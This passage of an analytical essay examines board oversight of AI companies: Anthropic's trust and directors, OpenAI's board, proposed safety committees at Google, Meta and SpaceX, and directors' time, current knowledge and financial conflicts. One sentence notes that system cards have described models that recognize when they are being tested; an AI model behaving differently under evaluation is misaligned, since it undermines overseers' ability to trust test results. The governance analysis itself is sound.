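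Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic wanted a steady board more than an expert one. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, said in late 2023 that "stability is a key" (TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), two weeks after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and taken him back. People who have run large companies are less likely to dismiss a chief executive without preparing for the reaction, and may be less likely to dismiss one at all.

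The trust's choices would matter less if the founders overruled it. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), thinks the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over delaying a model. A trustee who was also a respected safety researcher might be harder to overrule, because employees would be more likely to believe that trustee's warnings.

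### What to look for at Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored very low on board oversight in the study of twelve safety frameworks. The promise in the White House Accord now gives their parent companies a reason to name a safety committee.

Their boards have a harder job in one respect, because AI safety has to compete for time with products that already bring in most of the money. A director of Alphabet or Meta also oversees a huge advertising business, and a director of SpaceX oversees rockets and satellites. The companies could satisfy the promise without new directors by handing AI safety to an existing committee, such as audit. But audit committee members usually know about accounts and already have a full agenda.

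SpaceX might have an advantage over the other companies because it launches people into orbit. Its engineers estimate the chance of losing a crew, and some of its directors may have had to decide whether such an estimate was good enough. It is unclear whether any of them would apply the same standard to a chatbot.

When these companies announce their committees, outsiders can check the members' biographies to see how many have tested AI models, whether any has a career in information security, and whether the members with this experience are independent directors or executives.

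### What a biography can't show

The table lists no skills for D'Angelo, but it does not measure courage. He is the only current OpenAI director who has voted to dismiss the chief executive. That vote showed he will act against management when he believes he should, which nobody else on either board has had to show in public.

Directors' biographies also don't show how much time they have for the board. D'Angelo runs Quora, Kolter has a university job, and Christiano still advises the US government. Outsiders can't tell whether each of them spends a day a month on OpenAI or a day a week. That could matter more than the difference in expertise between a professor and a well-read generalist, since an expert who has only skimmed a model's safety report may know less about the model than a lawyer who has read the report carefully.

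A biography also can't show whether a director's knowledge is current. This will become a larger problem at Anthropic once most of the founders have gone. Its board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to KSL. Less than three years have passed since system cards first mentioned models that recognize tests. The trust can remove the directors it elects, so if the trustees noticed that a director's knowledge was out of date, they could replace that director.

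Directors' financial interests are easier to find out about, but a list of past jobs doesn't show them. NPR reports that each of Anthropic's co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion. If delaying a model cut the share price by 5%, each would lose over $1 billion on paper. Two of them sit on the board that would discuss the delay. But Anthropic's shares rose when it paused the release of new models in November, so delays don't always cost them money, and people that wealthy may not care about losing a billion dollars.

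Future jobs can create a similar conflict even for the trustees, who hold no shares. In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He was right to give up his seat, and nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But if trustees can expect to be considered for senior posts at the company, those who want one have a reason to stay on good terms with management. Anthropic could deal with this by making trustees wait a year or two after leaving the trust before they join the staff.
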